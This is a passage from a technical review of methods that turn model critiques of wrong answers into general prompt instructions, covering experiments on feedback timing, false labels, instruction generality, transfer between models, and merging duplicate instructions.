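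Just over half of the 3.4-point difference between the two kinds of self-critique comes from eliminating breakages, which is possible because the critic knows which solutions have passed. In the templates Xie and colleagues used to produce training critiques, a passing solution gets brief praise, a complete failure gets advice to start again, and a partial failure gets the exact error message and the test case. The extra repairs matter more to someone writing instructions, because these repairs depend on the critique identifying the cause. The 3.4-point figure may be inflated if the critic saw the same tests that later decided the score.

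The trained critic in the last row learned from 18,820 programming problems, earning a reward whenever its critique led to a working solution. It needs no tests when it criticises a new answer, and it helped GPT-4o, a stronger model, solve up to 23.5% more problems. But this approach requires training a model's weights.

In other subjects, tools can take the place of tests. *VerifiAgent* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2025) describes a checker that first looks for gaps and inconsistencies in an answer, then works on the question with a Python interpreter, a logic solver or a search engine. By default, GPT-4o both answered the questions and checked the answers. The checker's verdicts on MATH answers were right 85% of the time with the tools and 75% without them. A plain request to check the answer was also right 75% of the time, both on MATH and on ProverQA, a set of logic problems. GPT-4o solves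 about 75% of the ProverQA problems, so a checker that approved every answer would have done about as well on that set.

A reliable verdict lets the builder choose which answers to criticise, and for writing instructions this choice may matter more than the text of any one critique. *STEVE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used critiques from GPT-4o to improve a prompt for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Critiques of right answers didn't help, with accuracy going from 76.3% to 76.5% on GSM8K and from 77.9% to 76.1% on a counting task. Critiques of wrong answers raised accuracy to 84.1% on GSM8K and 92.2% on the counting task, and critiques of a mixture raised it to 82.5% and 87.1%. The starting prompt's scores vary by about three points elsewhere in the paper, so wrong answers alone were convincingly better than the mixture only on the counting task. The evidence that critiques of right answers don't help is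 clearer, and it matters for unaided critics, which often can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Even with a grader, the labels need checking, because failure labels in agent benchmarks aren't always reliable.

The evidence is mixed on whether more detailed results give better instructions. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites a finding by Lumer and colleagues that feedback on each dimension of an answer transfers better than a single score when the judge is unreliable. In *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate everyday apps. The agent, which ran on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, scored 78.4 with no instruction list. Lists it had written from pass/fail results lowered its average to 19.2, and lists from individual test results lowered it to 57.1. In a second set of runs, where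 the lists grew for longer, the order reversed, with 64.0 for pass/fail results and 46.6 for individual test results. Pham and colleagues also found that three runs of the same procedure can differ by more than 50 points, so the advantage of detail in the first set may be partly luck.

A stronger critic doesn't reliably produce a better prompt either. Xu and colleagues tried both GPT-4o and GPT-5 as the model that wrote the critiques and edited the prompt, and each produced the better final prompt on five of ten tasks. A stronger model did help with judging whether answers were right. Han and colleagues had GPT-4o answer MATH questions repeatedly until a checker approved, and replacing a GPT-4o checker with o1-mini, a reasoning model, raised the score from 74.0% to 78.0%. If the budget covers a stronger model for only one job, these results favor using it to decide which answers are wrong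 rather than to write the advice.

### Feedback before and after the answer

An instruction reaches the solver before it answers, whereas most critiques reach it afterwards, along with the failed attempt. Han and colleagues compared the two arrangements on answers that VerifiAgent had rejected. In what they call the precaution method, GPT-4o read the feedback and wrote a new solution. In post-editing, it corrected the old one. Each cell gives the accuracy for a new solution first and for an edited one second:

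| Feedback | MATH | ProverQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Incorrect" and nothing more | 69.7 / 71.7 | 76.0 / 77.3 | 84.3 / 84.7 |
| With the reason | 74.9 / 72.3 | 77.0 / 74.7 | 85.6 / 84.3 |
| With the reason and a suggested fix | 73.4 / 72.6 | 77.6 / 74.3 | 86.0 / 83.8 |

Accuracies on the three sets were 69.4, 75.3 and 84.3 before any feedback. When the feedback was only a verdict, editing the solution worked better than writing a new one on all three sets, so the results don't quite support Han and colleagues' conclusion that precaution consistently wins. Writing a new solution was better on every set once the model had a reason for the failure. On the logic and common-sense questions, editing with a reason left accuracy at or below its starting point.

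This result is encouraging for learned instructions, because a solver using one also reads a reason before answering. But the new solutions were for the same questions that the feedback was about. VerifiAgent solves each question with its tools before it judges the answer, and its suggested fixes include what the tools found, so the feedback may have revealed some answers.

When a model answered wrongly, Li and colleagues, in *Unleashing the True Potential of LLMs*, either told it that its answer contained factual errors and asked for a correct one, or ran the original question again with no feedback. Rerunning the question worked better in all 18 combinations of six models and three benchmarks. For Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 30.3% to 35.9% with feedback and to 45.5% with a rerun.

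The result doesn't show that critiques are useless, because the models had between 1 and 13 billion parameters and the corrective text was a generic notice with no information about the error. The result does suggest that a wrong answer in the context can lead a small model to repeat the mistake. Builders measuring a critique's value should therefore include a plain retry as a baseline and keep the failed answer out of the instruction.

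### Whether the critique has to be correct

Everything so far suggests that builders should work to get accurate critiques. Melcer and colleagues tested this in December 2025 by deliberately giving the critic wrong answers.

They tested the idea behind "textual gradients", which they call the gradient hypothesis. It holds that written feedback from a language model behaves like a gradient and that the chain rule applies to it. In calculus, the chain rule traces the effect of a parameter on the final error through each step in between. The textual version calls a model three times, first to say how the answer should change given its evaluation, then to say how the prompt should change to bring that about, and finally to rewrite the prompt. If the hypothesis holds, false labels should ruin the prompt, much as they would ruin ordinary training.

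The experiments used three datasets. GPQA Diamond has 198 expert-level science questions. Web of Lies gives a chain of statements about who lies and who tells the truth, then asks whether each of three people tells the truth, which is occasionally impossible to determine. Multistep Arithmetic defines new mathematical operations and asks the model to use them. Each dataset had 30 training questions and 50 validation questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet played every role and saw three training questions at a time, for ten rounds.

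In the unvalidated trials, each new prompt replaced the old one automatically. In the validated trials, the model wrote three candidates per round, and the best replaced the current prompt only if it scored higher on the validation questions. Melcer and colleagues ran 30 unvalidated and 5 validated trials for each configuration. To make the false labels, they moved the GPQA answer to the next option, invented a random answer for Web of Lies, and added a random integer between −10 and 10 to the arithmetic results.

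The false labels caused no significant loss in any of the twelve main comparisons. The smallest p-value was about 0.20, well above the significance threshold of 0.0125. Leaving out the labels hurt performance on Web of Lies, with p-values of 0.0022 or less in the unvalidated trials, but not on the other two datasets. Even a false label shows what form an answer should take, which may be why false labels did less harm on Web of Lies than no labels.

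Several other results fit poorly with the hypothesis:

- A single call that went straight from the evaluation to a new prompt did about as well as the three-call chain, except on Web of Lies without validation.
- Ten passes through the training questions produced no overfitting, and accuracy on those questions was about the same as after one pass.
- When the labels were consistently false, the prompts never taught the model to give the false answers.
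- Asking Claude to improve the prompt without showing it any questions raised accuracy on GPQA and Multistep Arithmetic. Feedback from training questions did better still on Multistep Arithmetic and Web of Lies.

Melcer and colleagues think the gains come mostly from help with the task's format and from general advice, such as reasoning step by step, being slow to conclude "unknown" or keeping the answer within the length limit. The prompts rarely contained an insight from any one question. *Lineage Is Memory* cites a similar 2024 finding by Ma and colleagues that prompt optimisers rely heavily on what the model already knows about a task. If that is right, the label matters little because the critique mainly leads the model to write down advice it could have given anyway.

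In one case study, a wrong critique led to a useful instruction. One prompt did unusually well on Web of Lies, so Melcer and colleagues tested each of its eight sections separately and found that the third made the difference. It instructed the solver never to accept "unknown" too early, on the false grounds that the puzzles always have definite answers. They traced the section to a round in which the solver had answered "unknown" for all three people in a puzzle. A critic without the answer key had replied that all three were telling the truth, though the status of one of them was impossible to determine. The resulting rule still raised the solver's score because it nearly banned "unknown", an answer the solver gave far too often. Critics that saw the true labels led to a milder and more accurate rule, which the solver often failed to follow.

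A second case study looked at why validation had helped on the same dataset. Keeping the best of five candidate prompts per round beat the unvalidated method (p = 0.0014), but testing a single candidate and rejecting it if it was worse did not (p = 0.44). Most of the benefit on this dataset seems to come from having more prompts to choose from.

The null results don't rule out harm from false labels. The unvalidated comparisons had a 79% chance of detecting a large effect (0.8 standard deviations), but the validated ones, with five trials, had only a 12% chance. Smaller losses could have gone undetected in both. In one exploratory comparison, false labels in the validation set did lower accuracy on Multistep Arithmetic (p = 0.024, with a threshold of 0.025), which hints that accurate labels may matter more for choosing a prompt than for writing it. The experiments also used only one model,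 which is understandable given the estimated $42,500 in token charges.

These findings do not fit easily with those of Xu and colleagues. With false labels, Claude must often have criticised right answers as if they were wrong, and similar criticism achieved nothing for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The models, tasks and starting prompts all differ, so either result could be the exception. Still, a general rule can be useful even if it came from a mistaken critique, as long as it suits the later questions.

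An agent that sees only pass/fail results can write bad rules. In the AppWorld experiments by Pham and colleagues, such an agent wrote that the call that ends a task should always include "a concrete, non-empty string literal" as the answer, though many of the tasks expect no answer. With rules like this in the prompt, the agent gave an answer on 69.0% of the tasks that expect none, compared with 37.5% without them. The model that reviewed the list of rules marked this one as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. When the agent could see which tests had failed, it wrote no such rule.

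## Rewriting a critique as an instruction that transfers

The AppWorld agent's rule to always supply an answer makes sense for tasks that ask a question. It did damage because it wasn't limited to those tasks. Anyone who rewrites a critique as an instruction has to choose how broadly it should apply to later questions, and can make it too narrow as well as too broad.

### One critique, three instructions

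Suppose a jacket costs $80, the price rises by 25% and then falls by 25%, and the solver answers that the jacket costs $80 again. A critic replies that the solver took the second 25% from the original $80. The price had reached $100 by then, so the cut is $25 and the jacket now costs $75. Here are three ways to rewrite that critique:

- Too specific: *When an $80 price rises by 25% and then falls by 25%, take the cut from $100.*
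- Usable: *If a problem gives a percentage, write down which amount it is a percentage of before calculating. Then work back from your answer and check that you get the amounts in the problem.*
- Too general: *Be careful with percentages.*

The usable version has a condition (the problem gives a percentage), an action (write down the amount) and a check (work back). It also covers the most later questions:

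| Later question | Likely mistake | Correct answer | Versions that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same jacket again | $80 | $75 | Specific, usable |
| A town of 2,000 people shrinks by 10%, then grows by 10% | 2,000 | 1,980 | Usable |
| A coat costs $60 after a 20% discount. What did it cost before? | $72 | $75 | Usable |
| $1,000 earns 5% simple interest a year for two years | $1,102.50 | $1,100 | Usable |

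"Be careful" might make the solver recheck its work, but a solver that treats equal rises and falls as cancelling out will probably do so again. The specific version also nearly gives away the answer, so it would inflate the score if the jacket question turned up in a test.

Small changes in wording matter even in the middle of the range. The instruction *Apply each percentage change to the result of the one before* is a natural summary of the critique, and it works for the jacket and the town. But it doesn't help with the coat, and it causes the mistake in the last row, because simple interest is always a percentage of the original $1,000. A builder who prefers this wording has to add an exception for simple interest.

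CAP-CoT's rewriting stage asks for a general directive that omits the details of the question, which leaves all of this to the model's judgement. Two systems from 2026 give the model more guidance.

### A template with room for exceptions

In *M2Note*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) work with vision-language models, which answer questions about images. When the solver gets a question wrong, a model (the same one or a stronger one) writes a note with four fields:

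- **Error pattern** (up to 60 words): the type of situation in which the mistake occurs, without specific numbers or names
- **Root cause** (up to 50 words): the gap in reasoning, such as ignoring a boundary condition
- **Strategy** (up to 120 words): steps or a checklist for similar problems, in "if…, then…" form where possible
- **Anti-patterns and boundary** (up to 80 words): one or two situations where the strategy should not be applied, and one or two likely misreadings of it

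For the jacket, simple interest would go in the last field.

The template encourages general notes but can't guarantee them. One note in the paper came from a question about how many saccharin molecules a given stock of atoms could make. Its strategy is to work out the molecular formula, divide the available atoms of each element by the number one molecule needs, and take the smallest result. Its boundary field excludes yields that depend on chemical equilibrium and stocks that contain impurities. This note would work for any compound. Another note, from a question about a classroom activity, is much narrower. Its advice is to reject options such as "News Program" and to tell a "Hot Seat" from a "Readers Theatre", which will rarely help with other questions.

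For each new question, M2Note inserts only the most similar note into the prompt, and only if it is similar enough. To make this matching work, each note has a label that names the domain, the type of problem and the method of solution. "Number theory" would be too broad, since it could match any problem about remainders. Because the label is narrow, the advice can be general. The solver also has to judge whether the note applies before using it.

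Li and colleagues process questions in batches of 16 and keep new notes only if accuracy on the same batch doesn't fall when the solver tries again. Here is what happened when they removed this retest or the solver's judgement of whether a note applies. The solver is Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, and the figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Set-up | MathVista (visual maths) | MMMU (academic subjects) | MMStar (general images) |
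|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | 73.2 | 67.1 | 62.1 |
| Notes without the retest | 76.2 | 65.7 | 62.7 |
| Notes without the applicability check | 76.2 | 67.8 | 64.1 |
| Notes with both | 77.3 | 68.4 | 63.9 |

Without the retest, the notes lowered the score on MMMU. The applicability check made little difference here but more with Qwen3-VL-Plus, a stronger model. Its MMMU score fell from 77.9 to 76.9 when it used notes without checking whether they applied, and rose to 79.7 when it checked. Another table gives 79.3 for what appears to be the same set-up, so half-point differences shouldn't be given much weight. The ablations cover retrieval, the retest and the applicability check but not the four fields, so there is no direct evidence that writing down exceptions helps.

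Across six benchmarks, the notes raised the average for Qwen3-VL-8B from 74.3 to 76.2 and the average for GPT-5.4 from 78.8 to 79.6. The API calls cost about $3 to $7. These gains are modest. Asking Qwen3-VL-8B to reason step by step without notes raised its average more, to 77.6, and adding notes to that gave 78.4. Only MathVista and MMMU used separate questions for learning. On the other four benchmarks, the system continued writing notes during the test.

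### Exceptions for wrong rules, new rules for gaps

When a solver with a set of rules makes a mistake, either a rule applied where it shouldn't have or no rule applied at all. These two kinds of mistake need different repairs, and *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has a separate template for each.

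The system sorts long documents into classes. Each rule recommends one class and has a trigger pattern, a list of exceptions and an example. If no rule applies, the system uses a default class. One learned rule predicts readmission for cancer patients discharged while their disease is unstable or under intensive treatment. Its exceptions include stable patients who haven't started treatment.

If a rule leads to a wrong prediction, a model reads the document and proposes exceptions, and a second call rewrites the rule to include them. If no rule applied and the default was wrong, the model describes the pattern that the existing rules missed. Another call groups these descriptions by correct class and writes new rules from them. The template for new rules asks for two or three specific indicators in each trigger, and for a "clear, actionable and strict rule" that picks out exceptional cases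 instead of average ones. This tends to make the rules more specific. A narrow rule is fairly safe because the default class covers the cases it leaves out.

The system starts with no rules and goes through six batches of 30 training documents. It saves every rule it writes, tests each one separately on 400 validation documents, and looks for the best combination of at most eight rules. Because it stores each rule's predictions, it can compare combinations without calling the model again.

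The scores in the next table are macro-F1. For each class, F1 combines the share of documents assigned to the class that belong there with the share of documents belonging there that the system found. Macro-F1 is the average of these F1 scores, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. GPT-4.1 mini made the predictions in all four rows. MIPROv2 and GEPA are other prompt optimisers.

| Method | Claims about contracts | Paper acceptance from reviews | Hospital readmission |
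|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | 0.743 | 0.789 | 0.517 |
| MIPROv2 | 0.753 | 0.779 | 0.541 |
| GEPA | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.450 |
| Rulebook | 0.790 | 0.795 | 0.597 |

The rulebook clearly won only on readmissions. It led there partly because Zhou and colleagues selected their rules by macro-F1, while MIPROv2 and GEPA optimised plain accuracy, which gives little weight to the 22% of patients who return to hospital. A small model with 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on all 7,000 to 8,600 training documents per task, beat the rulebook on all three tasks, scoring 0.847, 0.825 and 0.630.

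Rules didn't work well for every solver. When the untrained 4-billion-parameter model made the predictions, a rulebook lowered macro-F1 from 0.668 to 0.640 on contracts and from 0.707 to 0.681 on reviews, but raised the score from 0.517 to 0.561 on readmissions.

Rules written in response to failures can also become too specific as they accumulate. Kovács, Verdha and Recski (2026) measured this in *RuleChef*, where the rules are text-matching patterns that find personal information in court decisions. For items with a regular format, such as dates and case numbers, rules the model wrote in one pass had an F1 of 74.2. After several rounds of patching, F1 fell to 63.2 because the patches were too specific to the failures the model had seen. When Kovács and colleagues accepted only patches that held up on separate documents, F1 reached 83.5. Plain-language instructions may be more forgiving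 than text patterns, but they can also become too specific if the model writing them sees only failures.

### How earlier systems generalised

The main ideas behind these templates date from 2023 and 2024, when models were much weaker.

*ExpeL* (2023) obtains general insights by comparing attempts. It pairs a failed and a successful attempt at the same task and asks a model to update its list of insights, which helps identify what made the difference on that task. It then goes through groups of successes from different tasks to find what they have in common.

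*Failures Pave the Way* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2023) introduced TRAN, a method that writes "if…, then…" rules. After a mistake, GPT-3.5 receives the right answer, gives reasons for it and rewrites them as rules. One such rule was that if there is no information about a person's finances, then it isn't appropriate to assume that they are rich or poor. TRAN keeps a rule only if it corrects the question that produced it. This removes useless rules but not overly specific ones, since a rule that contains the answer would pass easily. If no rule passes, the model looks at similar earlier mistakes and tries to write one rule for all of them.

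On BBQ-Lite, a benchmark on social stereotypes, TRAN raised accuracy from 75.4% to 91.6%, compared with 85.3% for step-by-step prompting. BBQ-Lite suits TRAN unusually well because its questions follow templates, so one rule can fit many of them. Gains on three text classification tasks were 0.4 to 2.0 points. When Yang and colleagues removed the step that combines several mistakes, accuracy fell by 0.9 to 3.3 points on the three BBQ-Lite categories they tested. This is some evidence that rules based on several mistakes generalise better than rules based on one.

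*In-Context Principle Learning from Mistakes* (Zhang, Madaan and colleagues, 2024) has the most direct test of how general the instruction should be. Its method, LEAP, starts with the three to six worked examples that a prompt would contain anyway. The model answers each example 15 times, and for every wrong answer it explains the mistake and states a low-level principle. The request includes a reminder that the aim is a general principle and not "this one data point". The model then condenses the low-level principles into about five high-level ones that don't depend on any example. Each set of principles goes into its own prompt, along with the original examples.

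Neither version was consistently better. Over 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the high-level principles scored higher in nine and the low-level ones in seven. The best level seems to depend on the model:

| Model and benchmark | Examples only | With low-level principles | With high-level principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 72.05 | 79.55 | 78.60 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 36.35 | 39.30 | 39.65 |
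| GPT-4, MATH | 63.5 | 64.5 | 64.0 |
| Gemini Pro, DROP | 64.60 | 67.15 | 67.60 |
| Gemini Pro, HotpotQA | 28.25 | 23.70 | 25.50 |
| Gemini Pro, MATH | 31.1 | 29.7 | 30.3 |

GPT-4 did slightly better with the low-level principles on three of four benchmarks, while Gemini Pro did better with the high-level ones on all four. Zhang and colleagues found that the principles Gemini Pro wrote for HotpotQA were correct but wordy, repetitive and too focused on the examples. The condensed, high-level list is both shorter and more general, so either difference could explain its advantage with Gemini Pro. In preliminary experiments, open models wrote useful principles but failed to follow them.

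*MetaReflection* (Gupta, Kirtania et al., 2024) describes an instruction becoming more general over time. An agent that answered questions by searching Wikipedia first learned to include a person's profession when searching for that person. After a later failure, the model could either add a second instruction to include the release date when searching for a film, or replace the first with a broader one to include contextual details when searching for any entity. Gupta and colleagues warn that the broader instruction may be too vague for smaller models, which might then leave out the profession when searching for a person. Their system therefore tests new instructions on the current batch and a few validation questions, and returns to the old ones if the new ones do worse.

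MetaReflection raised GPT-4's accuracy by between 4% and 16.82%. Some of its most useful instructions were quite specific. For a task about security flaws in cloud configuration files, one instruction gave the setting that shows a resource is locked. General advice to read carefully wouldn't supply that fact, which comes up again in other files. Details that will recur, such as a setting in a widely used configuration language, belong in an instruction, but one-off details such as the jacket's $80 don't.

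### Kinds of instruction that go with gains

Some kinds of advice these systems produce may help more than others. Gong and Wen (2026) studied this in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, using records of nearly 20,000 prompt edits by three optimisers (MIPROv2, TextGrad and GEPA) working with five models on 11 benchmarks. The main analysis uses only the 2,095 edits by MIPROv2. The other 17,708 serve as a rough check on the direction of the results.

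GPT-4o scored the prompts from 1 to 10 on 12 features, such as clarity, redundant text and encouragement to monitor one's own reasoning. For each feature and each of five task types, Gong and Wen compared the change in accuracy after edits that raised its score with the change after other edits. They weighted the edits to account for differences in the starting prompts.

That makes 60 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about three would look significant by chance. Eleven did, and two remained significant after correction for the number of tests. On sequential tasks, edits that added self-monitoring were associated with a gain of 6.2 percentage points relative to other edits, and edits that added redundant text with a loss of 6.0.

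Both results come from a single exercise, last letters, in which the model joins the final letters of several words, so "sequential tasks" is too broad a name for the evidence. The measure of redundant text is also doubtful. On the same exercise, longer prompts went with a gain of 9.7 points, though this result is uncorrected. Perhaps redundancy hurts and length doesn't, but GPT-4o's scores may also be poor. Gong and Wen expected 19 correlations between the scores and measurable properties of the text, but only 7 appeared.

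A separate set of 15 tests covered the wording that edits inserted, and two more associations remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Phrases such as "make sure to", "ensure" and "do not" were associated with a loss of 10.3 points on maths. Requests to be brief or simple were associated with a loss of 8.3 points on logic puzzles, possibly because they cut the reasoning short. The maths result comes mostly from one set of easy word problems, MultiArith. The maths prompts already averaged 97% before the edits, so accuracy could fall much further than it could rise.

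The study is observational, so none of this shows that the wording caused the change. An optimiser may add "make sure to explain your reasoning" because the current prompt is already failing, and one edit often changes several things at once. The results are at most a mild reason to prefer a specific check, like working back from the answer, over a general reminder. A builder can test this on their own task by running the same questions with each version of the prompt.

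### New questions, new tasks and other models

An instruction can transfer to new questions of the same kind, to a different task, or to a different model. An instruction that transfers in one of these ways won't necessarily transfer in the others.

The evidence for transfer is strongest on new questions of the same kind. LEAP's principles, learned from a handful of examples, raised GPT-4's score on 2,000 DROP questions by up to 7.5 points. In one of TRAN's experiments, Yang and colleagues learned rules from 200 BBQ-Lite questions per category and tested them on 50 others, and average accuracy rose from 72.0% to 85.1%. When the prompt already contained worked examples, the rules helped less, raising accuracy from 83.7% to 88.0%. M2Note's gains were also smaller when the solver reasoned step by step. A builder who measures instructions against a bare prompt will therefore probably overestimate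 how much they add to a good one.

There is much less evidence about transfer to new tasks. Yang and colleagues tried the rules from each BBQ-Lite category on the other categories, and most pairs showed a gain. Rules learned from questions about physical appearance raised accuracy on questions about socioeconomic status by 10%, or only about five questions out of 50. Rules learned from the socioeconomic questions themselves did not improve accuracy.

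Oddly, the appearance rule that TRAN used most often on the socioeconomic questions was about people who approve of corporal punishment. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the rules capture general social knowledge. Almost any rule of this kind may also prompt the model to judge people by what the text reports about them. All the categories test stereotypes in the same format, so this is at most transfer between closely related tasks. Gong and Wen's results suggest caution about transfer between less similar tasks. Redundant text was associated with a gain of 3.2 points on common-sense questions but a loss on last-letter questions, although the common-sense result was not significant after correction.

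M2Note provides the best evidence on transfer between models because Li and colleagues varied both whose mistakes the notes described and which model wrote them. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same solver without notes. All the models belong to the Qwen3-VL family.

| Solver | Whose mistakes | Who wrote the notes | MathVista | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
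| 8B | Its own | 8B | +4.1 | +1.3 |
| 8B | Its own | Plus | +5.1 | +1.8 |
| 8B | Plus's | Plus | +1.5 | +0.3 |
| Plus | Its own | Plus | +2.0 | +1.4 |
| Plus | 8B's | 8B | +0.7 | −1.1 |
| 32B | 8B's | 8B | +0.3 | +1.0 |

Notes from another model's mistakes usually helped a little, but they lowered the Plus model's score on MMMU. For the 8B solver, notes by the stronger Plus model worked best when they described the 8B model's mistakes and much less well when they described the Plus model's own. Whose mistakes the notes describe seems to matter more than the skill of the writer, at least within this model family. Transfer between families may be even harder, since GLM-5.2 lost its gains when it switched to LongCat-2.0's lessons. A builder who changes the solver will probably need to collect new mistakes from it, even if the old notes look general.

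## Merging duplicates and placing instructions in role prompts

A solver that makes the same mistake on twenty questions can result in twenty notes about it. Unless someone merges them, they take up unnecessary space in the prompt, and some may contradict each other.

### Finding duplicates

The usual way to find duplicates uses an embedding model, a neural network that turns a text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Texts that people use in similar contexts get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors a and b line up:

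cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Vectors in the same direction score 1 and vectors at right angles score 0. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96.

De-duplication then takes four steps:

1. Turn each instruction into a vector.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair.
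3. Group the instructions whose similarity is above a threshold.
4. Keep one instruction from each group, or have a model write one that covers the whole group.

Take these five instructions:

- **A:** After squaring both sides of an equation, substitute each candidate into the original.
- **B:** After any step that can add solutions, test every candidate in the original equation.
- **C:** If a problem gives a percentage, write down which amount it is a percentage of.
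- **D:** Round every intermediate result to two decimal places.
- **E:** Do not round any intermediate result to two decimal places.

The similarities below are illustrative and don't come from a real embedding model:

| | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| B | | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| C | | | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| D | | | | 0.95 |

With a threshold of 0.85, A and B form one group, D and E form another, and C stays on its own. Merging A and B is correct, but D and E should not be merged because they give opposite advice. If the system keeps one of them, the choice is arbitrary, and if a model combines them, the result may be something like "take care with rounding", which leaves the conflict unresolved. Raising the threshold to 0.90 makes matters worse, because the true duplicates separate and the opposites still merge.

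Real embeddings have the same weakness. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of two long sentences about grants, identical except that one has "may be available" and the other "may very well be available". Their similarity was 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes the problem to embedding models learning what words mean from the words around them. "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" have nearly all their words in common. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that most general-purpose embedding models failed a simple test of whether a sentence is much closer to its paraphrase than to its negation.

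De-duplication therefore needs a contradiction check. Before merging a group, a model can answer one question about it: is there a problem on which a solver couldn't follow all of these instructions? If there is, the next step is to look at the questions the instructions came from. Suppose D came from an invoice with three items at $1.06 and a 10% tax that the shop rounds on each line. The tax is 3 × $0.11 = $0.33, while rounding only the total would give $0.32. E came from a compound-interest problem where early rounding spoiled the answer. Both lessons were right for their own questions, so the merged instruction needs a condition: *Keep full precision until the final answer, unless the problem calls for rounding at each step.*

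The check for conflicts should also cover instructions that don't look alike. "Show every step" and "answer in one sentence" conflict but have little wording in common. Comparing 40 instructions pair by pair would take 780 comparisons, but a model can check the whole list in one call.

The right threshold differs between embedding models, so it helps to label a few dozen pairs by hand and see where the true duplicates fall. Groups can form chains, in which the first instruction resembles the second and the second resembles the third, but the first and third have little in common. Requiring every pair in a group to pass the threshold prevents this.

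### What the most general version leaves out

CAP-CoT's merging stage keeps the most general instruction in each group. In the example, it would keep B and drop A. A solver that has just squared an equation would then have to recognise that squaring can add solutions. A strong model will probably manage that, but Gupta and colleagues' warning about broad instructions and smaller models also applies here.

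Merging loses more when the specific version contains a fact or an exception, such as the one for simple interest. Keeping the general wording and adding the specific cases as examples is usually better: *After any step that can add solutions, such as squaring both sides or combining logarithms, test every candidate in the original equation.* This makes the prompt a few words longer. Storing the original instructions and their questions outside the prompt adds no work at answering time and lets a builder undo a bad merge.

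A preference for general wording does more damage when a system applies it over and over. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call the result brevity bias in *Agentic Context Engineering*. They cite work on prompts for generating software tests, where repeated optimisation kept producing near-identical, generic instructions such as "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected".

### Editing entries instead of rewriting the list

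Zhang and colleagues also describe a more sudden loss, which they call context collapse. An earlier system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, has a model rewrite its entire memory at each step. In a run on AppWorld, the memory had grown to 18,282 tokens by step 60, and accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite shrank it to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% of an agent with no memory. They picked this one run as a case study, so it shows that collapse can happen but not how often.

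The ACE method adds new entries to the list and never asks a model to rewrite the whole list. One model plays three roles. The generator attempts a task and flags the entries that helped or misled it. The reflector works out lessons from the attempt, and the curator writes entries for the lessons that the list lacks. Ordinary code then adds these entries to the list. Each entry has an identifier, a short text, and counters for how often the model has marked it helpful or harmful. ACE removes duplicates by comparing embeddings, either after every update or only when the list outgrows the context window.

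An ablation on AppWorld's standard test tasks supports this design. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed 63.7% of the tasks without ACE, 67.3% with ACE but no incremental updates, and 76.2% with both. Incremental updates, which leave old entries unchanged, account for 8.9 points of the 12.5-point gain.

Averaged over AppWorld's four measures, ACE raised the score from 42.4 to 59.4, compared with 46.4 for GEPA, which searches for one good prompt. ACE reached 57.2 without answer labels, because running the agent's code shows whether much of it worked. Financial questions provide no such feedback. On FiNER, which asks for the type of each figure in a company filing, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 78.3% with labels but only to 71.1% without them. When ACE updated its list without labels during the test, accuracy fell to 67.3%.

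ACE's results give little guidance on where to set the de-duplication threshold. FiNER accuracy was 77.0% at a threshold of 50%, 73.9% at 70% and 78.6% at 90%. There is no obvious reason for the middle setting to be the worst, so these differences are probably mostly noise. The counters also depend on the model's judgement, and the reviewing model in Pham and colleagues' experiments mistook a damaging rule for a helpful one. Zhang and colleagues mention contradiction detection only as a possible extension, so ACE as tested has no specific protection against a pair like D and E.

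*Generalizable Self-Evolving Memory for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Liang, Bei and colleagues, March 2026) describes MemAPO, a system that rewrites stored entries one at a time, and only when a new failure adds something. If the solver still has the wrong answer after its retries, a model summarises what went wrong in a one-sentence error pattern. The system compares this sentence with the stored patterns and saves it as a new entry if none has a similarity above 0.7. Otherwise, the model checks whether the new failure adds anything to the matching pattern and the earlier failures behind it. If it does, the model rewrites the pattern to cover the old and new cases.

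Suppose the stored pattern is about false roots after squaring. A logarithm problem with a false root would broaden the pattern, because combining logarithms is a different kind of step, but another square-root problem would leave it unchanged. The model also receives the earlier failures when it rewrites the pattern, so it can check that the new wording still covers them. CAP-CoT's merging stage, by contrast, compares only the instructions.

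MemAPO also stores templates, which are strategies from questions the solver got right. It tests rewrites of templates, but not of error patterns. The system draws three of the template's earlier questions and accepts the new strategy only if it solves all three. Otherwise, the new strategy becomes a separate template.

With GPT-4o mini, MemAPO averaged 70.7% over six reasoning and exam tasks, compared with 63.6% for TextGrad and 48.8% for plain questions. It also cost less to run than TextGrad, at $0.31 per optimisation against $0.70. Liang and colleagues tested the two kinds of memory separately on two sets of maths questions:

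| Memory in the prompt | AQuA-RAT (%) | Gaokao MathQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7 | 39.4 |
| Error patterns | 77.9 | 60.2 |
| Templates | 80.5 | 61.0 |
| Both | 82.5 | 62.2 |

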